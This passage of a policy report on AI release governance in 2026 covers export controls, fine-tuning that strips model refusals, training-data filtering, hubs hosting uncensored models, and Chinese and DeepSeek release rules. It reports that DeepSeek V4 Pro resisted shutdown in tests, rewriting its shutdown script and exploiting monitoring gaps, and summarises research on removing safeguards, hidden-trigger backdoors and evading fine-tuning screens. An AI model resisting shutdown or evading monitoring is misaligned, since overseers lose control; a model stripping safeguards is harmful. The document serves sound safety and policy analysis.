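The legal basis was less secure than the technical control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips bound for particular buyers in China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts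 about whether laws on transferring technology cover merely using a model, since a user who sends a question never receives the weights.

The procedure had few checks. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. That suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published its reasons.

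The government could also influence a release without a formal order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said the company needed no permission. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears contrasts these improvised measures with China's filing system, whose published requirements let companies plan. He is right that China's system is more predictable, but its filing tests wouldn't have measured the hacking ability that worried Washington. He thinks regulators could add such tests without a new legal theory. According to the geopolitical intelligence firm RANE, Chinese officials were also discussing export restrictions in July that could cover both open-weight and closed advanced models.

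Anthropic itself says a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Such a process would need an emergency procedure, because a serious jailbreak could spread within hours. An immediate but short suspension, followed by written reasons and an independent review within days, would keep most of the speed of the June order and give the company something specific to answer or fix.

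## Fine-tuning and the duties of those who modify a model

Anthropic could give every user of Claude Fable 5 a new filter in July 2026 because the filter runs alongside the model on a company's servers. Other safeguards are in the model's weights, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo that training or teach a model new abilities. Undoing refusals is cheap, but adding a dangerous ability usually takes more money, data and skill, so a law based on the size of a modification is more likely to cover it.

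### Removing refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
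|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 such examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience but contain nothing harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

(The starting figures vary because the researchers used different system prompts with different data.)

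Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, can also weaken a model's refusals, so a customer with no bad intentions can do this without noticing.

Those two models are long out of date, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 of them against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. Every model was vulnerable to at least one method that lowered its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Every model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

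Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist attack. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of such defences. The inventors often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjusting the weights), but the best lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. A developer's claim that its model's refusals resist tampering therefore deserves little trust until an outsider has tried to remove them.

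### Adding an ability

OpenAI measured both effects before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities stayed intact.

The team then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

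In biology, the model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's tests, but it did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" risk, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Human experts remained better than the model at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

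The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The team trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. It failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

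OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High risk in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. They hadn't fine-tuned those models, so if anything the comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But the training dataset was fairly small, and the team did not try teaching the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier, so a determined attacker might have got further.

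The result also applies only to one model from 2025. In July of that year, OpenAI was already treating one of its hosted products as High risk in biology, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by less than a year. A developer that repeats the exercise with a leading open-weight model today should expect to find more risk, especially in hacking. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases that each add a little risk could together reach a dangerous level.

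### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals helps an attacker much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects but scored no better than chance on the harder version of a test of dangerous biology.

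The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology through fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

The computing required is still a small obstacle. One of these attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at the rental price assumed earlier. Good data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of scientific papers on related but fairly harmless subjects, and creating that collection and its companion datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000. Assembling dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise.

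A filtered model could still use the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that a model adds little if people can easily find and read the text themselves. This is less reassuring for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine their contents.

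Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can stop a model from learning precise facts that appear in few documents, but not tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking would probably be hard to filter out too, because it draws on ordinary programming skill that developers want their models to have. Mild filtering may achieve nothing even in biology. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

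Developers of specialised biology models have favoured filtering the training data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers have since improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

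The strongest results of 2026 come from methods that go beyond removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the lost ability after this filtering as after a leading "unlearning" method, which is applied to a finished model.

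*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with regular training steps that pushed the model away from some of the removed medical documents. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The combined method required about three times as many tokens as filtering alone for the smallest model and twenty times as many for the largest, with only a small loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training.

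That looks far weaker than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. A model probably learns a field's vocabulary and style long before its facts. All these experiments used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge and models much smaller than today's best, so the numbers may not hold for a frontier model.

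### What the developer can still see

Before release, the developer can decide what its model learns, test modified versions and withhold the weights. OpenAI, like Tse and colleagues, states that assessments of open-weight releases should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers has several further chances to act:

- **Screening the data.** OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used for training. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, but neither flagged the ten examples that taught obedience.
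- **Adding safe data.** When the researchers mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 23% instead of 92%.
- **Testing the result.** This can fail as well. Qi and colleagues trained a version that gave harmful answers to 4% of the instructions, but to 63% when the request included a few secret words.

Screening tools have surely improved since 2023, but a customer can still design fine-tuning data to get past them, as the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 showed. The developer's best protection is that the altered model stays on its servers, where the developer can monitor it and shut it down.

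Hossain and colleagues note that defences applied during or after fine-tuning assume that somebody controls the process, which is true of a hosted service but not of a model with open weights. Only whoever modifies such a model, and any host, will know that the new copy exists.

### What model hubs can remove

Many modified copies end up on a *model hub*, a host such as Hugging Face that stores weights for download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had published 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy.

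Removing a model's refusals used to require some knowledge of its internals, but a free tool released in late 2025 made it possible with a single command. The number of new original modifications of this kind rose from about 89 per month before the release to about 338 per month after it.

A hub can delete a model, close an account or restrict who may download a file. Hugging Face already restricts some files. For example, researchers must apply to see the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks. But a hub cannot delete what people have already downloaded. An account responsible for 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, along with its models. 10a Labs does not report who removed them or why, but says that copies remain elsewhere.

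Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs argues that changes at a few large redistributors would affect availability more than action against the many original makers. That is plausible in the short term, although others could take over the work. Closing the accounts would also remove a lot of harmless material, since one of the three belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, very few of them uncensored.

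The models are easy to find for now because uploaders advertise them. 10a Labs searched for words such as "uncensored" in several languages, though about 30% of the results were irrelevant. If hubs began deleting whatever matched those words, uploaders would choose other names. A hub would then have to run suspicious models on harmful test questions. It can do this because it has the weights, but the testing would cost money.

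Of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Many of the models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters. It would make more sense for hubs to concentrate on altered copies of models that tests have shown to be dangerous once their refusals are removed than to delete every uncensored model. To do this, they would need the original developer's test results.

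Hubs would also have to act together. The instructions for 43% of those applications mention Ollama, a separate registry and tool for running models, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The law gives hubs little guidance. The Hangzhou courts held a platform liable for its users' fine-tuning, but that platform also displayed and ran the results, unlike a hub that only stores files.

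### Three ways to assign the duties

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for modifications, and suggest that governments may do best to combine them.

| Policy | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | Register, document changes, test the altered model, report incidents | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Modifiers are numerous, often small, and may know little about the original model |
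| Duties on the original developer | Test likely modifications, vet and monitor customers who fine-tune, limit risky changes | Affects a few companies with the means to comply | The developer can't foresee every change, and may forbid useful ones to protect itself |
| Liability or voluntary guidance | Clarify how negligence law applies, publish good practice | Brings no new companies under regulation | Victims may struggle to prove carelessness, and modifiers can ignore guidance |

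The paper recommends that governments begin by issuing guidance. If they later regulate original developers, the rules should require those developers to consider how others might change their models, identify the modifications that would create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where feasible. The paper favors starting with original developers rather than modifiers because this keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several large developers already do. It acknowledges that many of these measures are impractical for open models.

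Direct duties on modifiers would come later, if harm from modified models continued despite the other measures. The paper reported in 2025 that verified cases were surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm and because journalists seldom check whether anyone had changed the model. This weakens the argument for waiting, since evidence may stay scarce even if harm becomes common. Waiting for cases would also be a poor policy when the possible harm involves a pathogen.

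If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues propose to cover only those who change a model that is already regulated. The modifier must also meet one of two conditions:

- it significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly; or
- it had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, a marked improvement in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute.

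Under the proposal, anyone who modifies a model using more than a set amount of compute would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it. That amount might initially be 10% of the threshold at which the original model comes under regulation. The proposal also allows an exemption if the developer has shown that the model is harmless even without safeguards.

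Aviation has a similar rule. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a further certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft.

Removing a model's refusals takes little compute, and the proposal handles this much better than the EU's one-third compute threshold because the modifier's duties depend on what they did to the safeguards. It also differs from SB 1047, which held only the original developer responsible for small changes.

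### A hospital, an anonymous uploader and a specialist firm

Suppose a hospital downloads a powerful open-weight model and fine-tunes it on discharge letters to summarise patient records. The Alpaca result suggests that the fine-tuning could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Under the proposal, the hospital would not have to register, because it had not knowingly altered the safeguards and had no reason to suspect a serious risk. That is sensible, since a hospital lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

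The word "knowingly" creates a problem, however. A hospital that repeats the safety tests after fine-tuning may find that the model's refusals have weakened, and so acquire duties that a less careful hospital avoids. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing a simple test with the weights, and hospitals could be given guidance to run it. Liability also works fairly well here, because an injured patient knows whom to sue and a court can ask whether the hospital checked its altered model.

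An anonymous uploader who removes the refusals from the same model and publishes the result would clearly fall under the direct duties, but will not register. A regulator may never identify the uploader, and victims would have nobody to sue. The developer could have acted before release by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model or keeping the weights private. After release, only the hub can do much. A legal duty on the uploader could still help, because it would make the upload unlawful and give the hub a clear reason to remove it.

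Some of those who remove safeguards are easy to find. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French developer Mistral. If the original model were powerful enough to be regulated, imposing duties directly on a business like this would be effective, because it has customers and income to lose.

Duties on those who modify a model would work best on a firm that adds heavy further training. Suppose a security company takes an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and spends another 2 × 10^24 FLOP teaching it to find software flaws. At the prices assumed earlier, this further training costs about $3.4 million. The company is far below the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute, which would be 10^25 FLOP for this model. But it is above the 10^24 FLOP threshold that Williams and colleagues would use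 if regulation began at 10^25, and the model's improved hacking ability should bring the company under their proposal anyway.

The company that fine-tuned the model knows what it trained the model to do, has the weights and can afford to test the result. The original developer could hardly have predicted that training and may learn of it only if the company publishes something. Placing duties on the developer alone would also leave a loophole. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training that the developer itself is not allowed to do.

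## Chinese open-weight models and the export controls of 2026

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In blind tests by software developers, it beat every rival on a leaderboard for frontend coding, which means writing the parts of a website or app that users see. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Dean Ball was surprised Beijing still let a model this capable out with open weights. (Ball co-wrote the argument for regulating frontier developers as companies, and now works at OpenAI.)

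For eleven days, Moonshot could have changed K3 for every user or withdrawn it. Since then, it has been unable to change or withdraw the copies that other people downloaded.

Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, making them the largest family of models there. If Alibaba assigned one full-time employee to examine each derivative for an hour, the work would take about 50 years. In 2025, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time.

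### Publishing weights under the 2023 rules

China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and downloadable model weights are probably not such a service. If they are not, a laboratory in Hangzhou that uploaded a model's weights to a foreign hub, and offered no chatbot or API, would have nothing to file under the Measures, however capable the model was.

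Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek run services in China, but a filing for the Kimi chatbot, which includes tests for forbidden content, does not establish whether K3's weights should be public.

### What outside tests have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro failed almost completely in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

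DeepSeek released an improved version of V4 Pro in August and paid Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, to test it. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for a test that a developer pays for. They are also a change for DeepSeek, which, according to Digitimes, had completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks without disclosing the scope or timing.

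Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one, with only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. But the model sometimes resisted being switched off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had described similar weaknesses in October. In those tests, DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

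The guardrails are filters on the provider's servers, so nobody who downloads the weights gets them. A firm that runs V4 Pro on its own computers therefore starts with the 40% version unless it builds its own filters. The percentages come from an artificial test and don't show how often the model would do this in ordinary work, but the difference between them depends entirely on whoever runs the model. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes this as a problem for companies that prefer to host their own models, often to keep their data in-house.

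A careless firm could fix this with some effort, but a malicious one would not want to. The researchers warned that people with enough technical skill could bypass the August version's improvements altogether. Refusals have been cheaply removed from other open-weight models, which suggests the same.

### Why Beijing favours open weights

The Chinese government blocks foreign websites but lets its companies give away models that nobody can recall. Cheung and Wang explain this mainly by China's shortage of computing power. Publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it on their own computers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion.

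Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their chips and software to a model directly. But Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Another reason is independence. With the weights, a ministry, bank or army can run a model offline, fine-tune it on classified data and keep using it whatever happens abroad. In June, Anthropic suspended two models overnight on Washington's orders, which showed foreign customers that they can lose access to a hosted model. Chinese models appeal to other countries for the same reason. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them, an approach he calls "using technology to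 carry rules".

The companies have their own motives for releasing open models. A product director at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, told an interviewer that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because people there won't accept its API. By contrast, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba published most Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API.

A senior engineer at Zhipu made a more reassuring argument to Cheung and Wang, that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. In the engineer's view, few people have the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. This is reasonable for rival states but less convincing for a criminal group, which could rent a few dozen chips for a month and needs to succeed only once. The argument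 also covers only threats to China, although attackers anywhere can use a published model.

### Proposals for tiered control

Chinese scholars have looked for a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. At a roundtable in May 2026, convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
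- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled group.

Even the lightest level would be new, because it would impose a duty on developers who publish a model, whether or not they offer a service.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, covering any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons test is sensible, although somebody would have to decide how much help is too much. The vulnerability test is too broad. In June, Anthropic found that several models less capable than its own, including the earlier Kimi K2.7, could find the software flaws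 that had worried Washington. Taken literally, Huang's list would stop the publication of nearly every good programming model, including those that defenders use to repair their own software.

Officials were also considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The commerce ministry discussed these limits, which might have applied only to future models, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that officials also talked about making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. China's first formal step came three months later.

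### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export the state bans or restricts. It also requires companies to register certain exports while the ministries work on the final version of the catalogue. The registration requirement took effect the same day.

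According to the text from 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, exporters must register before they do any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfer ownership of it abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- license technology from China for use abroad;
- change its owner or actual controller to a foreign entity;
- export it in some other way for which the ministry has expressly required registration.

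The duty also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. They don't have to submit safety tests, and the announcement does not mention the ministry refusing a registration.

These questions suit a sale to a known customer much better than the publication of weights, which has no price, no single destination and no list of recipients. Publishing weights presumably counts as licensing technology for use abroad, since the developer attaches a licence, and the first reported registrations suggest that the ministry treats it this way.

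The draft catalogue would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which could be exported only with a licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), an interview with a ministry spokesperson, gives examples. The ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted.

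### Which models the draft would restrict

A large model could be restricted if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in ability, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

The compute figure is the same as in California's SB 53, but the other two tests could cover models that SB 53 does not. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula in the EU's guidelines, its training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of California's threshold and just under the EU's, but the model is well above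 the Chinese parameter limit if that test counts all the parameters.

The top-ten test could also cover a small but unusually good model. This sensibly answers the complaint that compute is a poor guide to ability, but a developer may find the test hard to apply. A model can rank differently in programming, biology and conversation, and its developer can't know its rank for certain before training ends. Its status could change within a week because a competitor released a better model.

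According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft would also ban the export of models of any size trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", both categories in Chinese data security law. It would restrict exports of agents above a certain level of performance and ban exports of those made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

### Services outside, weights inside

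The ministry's spokesperson said the key question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a company lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app, website or other online software, the model stays where it is, so the export rules don't apply. Installing the model on computers abroad does move the technology.

The Interim Measures work the other way round. The table compares them with the draft catalogue for a large model in the restricted category.

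| What a Chinese company does with the model | Interim Measures of 2023 | Draft export catalogue of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the mainland public | Apply | Does not apply |
| Offers an API, app or website only to users abroad | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Supplies a lightweight version for devices abroad | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| Installs the weights in its own cloud abroad | Do not apply | Applies, with an automatic licence possible |
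| Installs the weights on a foreign customer's servers | Do not apply | Applies, normally with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Probably do not apply | Applies, with an automatic licence |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Do not apply | Does not apply |

The draft would place the duty on the exporter, who need not be the developer. If a Chinese bank wanted to send a restricted model's weights to its London branch, the bank would presumably have to apply for permission. This matches who controls the weights quite well, because anyone who has the file can pass it on.

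The rules treat publication much more leniently. The ministry says automatic licences will let companies open-source AI technology almost as soon as they report it. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so K3 would be exempt even if it met one of the tests. This exemption is realistic, since no licence could bring the copies back. The exemption might not cover a new version that someone in China made by training K3 further, because that version would not yet be public.

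If a Chinese company offered a powerful model only to foreigners through an API, neither the Interim Measures nor the draft catalogue would apply. The company could still see the requests and cut off a customer, but any legal duty to do so would have to come from other Chinese laws or the laws of the customer's country.

The spokesperson's exclusion for API and app access refers to models in the *restricted* category. It is less clear whether a company could offer foreigners access to a model in the banned category, such as one trained on core data.

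### The first registrations

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. That was six days after the duty took effect, so registration evidently doesn't delay a release for long.

In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions and that The Next Web had not verified the post. Some English reports said the companies had obtained approval or rights. The Chinese post says only that they completed the registration, releases and licensing, which fits better with a duty to inform the ministry than with a review.

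The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have adopted the catalogue by early December, so companies still have to register but don't yet need the new licences.

### Safety or protection of technology

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson said malicious code made with AI could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. If such technology reached non-state actors, it could endanger other countries as well as China. The controls are also meant to keep AI under human control.

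The ban on exporting malware technology does serve that purpose. For large models, however, the design of the controls suggests that protecting China's technology matters more:

- A foreign hacker can use a restricted model through its API without any export licence being involved.
- Publishing the weights gives them to everyone and can't be undone, yet this gets an automatic licence, while a private installation for one foreign company normally doesn't.
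- The registration form asks about the buyer and the price but not about dangerous capabilities.
- The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. A model that could help make a pathogen is just as dangerous after ten better ones have appeared.

Supporters of the draft state this aim openly. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that the catalogue needs regular updates to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. Yuyuan Tantian says it will help officials find and stop illegal transfers disguised as business cooperation. The draft also restricts a technology for making polysilicon, a solar panel material that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

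Export controls can still have some value for safety. An ordinary licence for a private installation lets officials ask who the customer is, which could keep a capable model's weights away from a buyer with poor security or bad intentions. The automatic licence involves little scrutiny, but it would give the state notice of what a developer is about to release. The 2023 Measures give regulators no such notice from a developer that only publishes weights. The ministries could later require test results at that point, or withdraw the automatic licence for models above a certain level of danger. This would be close to Chen's proposal.

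Export controls cannot address all of the danger, because it starts when a developer in China trains the model. The developer may use the model internally or install it for customers in China without exporting anything, and anyone who steals the weights will bypass the licensing process.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide which weights to release. In the most important case, the policy is stricter than the draft catalogue, under which the ministries would automatically license the publication of a restricted model. DeepSeek says it will withhold the weights of its most capable models unless it can show a margin of safety.

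The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are nearly the same as the systemic risks in the EU's rules, possibly because DeepSeek's models are available in Europe and the EU's exemption for open-source models doesn't extend to those with systemic risk. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably guide, change or shut down a model. Loss of control includes self-copying, deception, seeking power and building or improving other AI systems without human direction.

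In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek assesses hosted services separately from open weights, so permission to offer a model online doesn't include permission to publish it. Any model it plans to publish must also be tested without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that people who download the weights don't get those filters. Concordia's shutdown test shows how much the missing filters can matter.

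DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that people can use only through a company's servers.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What must happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | An analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", strict safeguards, tests without filters, and the committee's approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
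| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | The same analysis, showing a recorded safety margin, and the committee's approval |

Each risk area gets its own level, regardless of the model's overall ranking, so a model could be L1 in manipulation and L3 in hacking. This is a clear improvement on measures such as compute or a top-ten world ranking, which reduce a model to one number.

At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, according to 程茜's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). One example would be leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

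Every release will come with a model card that describes the model's limitations, the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing. The card will inform the people who run the model. It could also help DeepSeek in court, because the 2026 opinions of the Supreme People's Court are more lenient toward open-source developers that have explained their software's risks. The policy also relies on licence terms to cover harmful uses, but DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for almost anything.

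A new ethics committee at DeepSeek approves publication at L2 and L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may also invite outside experts. So most of the people deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish will work for the company that benefits from publishing it. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict. 程茜 writes that DeepSeek still has to work out how to measure a safety margin.

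No Chinese law requires the policy, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. But it places the decision with the developer, which can run the tests and can still withhold the weights.

### When an equal model is already open

DeepSeek's lowest level depends on an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a stronger model is free to download, an attacker will probably use that one, so holding back a weaker model will not make anyone much safer. The public would lose a useful product, and the developer would lose users to a competitor.

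The argument is limited but sound, provided it compares the right models. DeepSeek is right not to treat a hosted model as freely available to attackers, because the provider can still read suspicious requests, add a filter or close an account. An open-weight model with the same abilities therefore adds a new danger. DeepSeek is also right to compare models area by area, since models with equal scores in general knowledge may differ greatly in biology.

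But models with equal abilities are not always equally useful to an attacker. One might need a cluster of expensive chips, while another runs on a single machine. If the second becomes available, many more people can misuse the same ability, even though the best test score hasn't changed.

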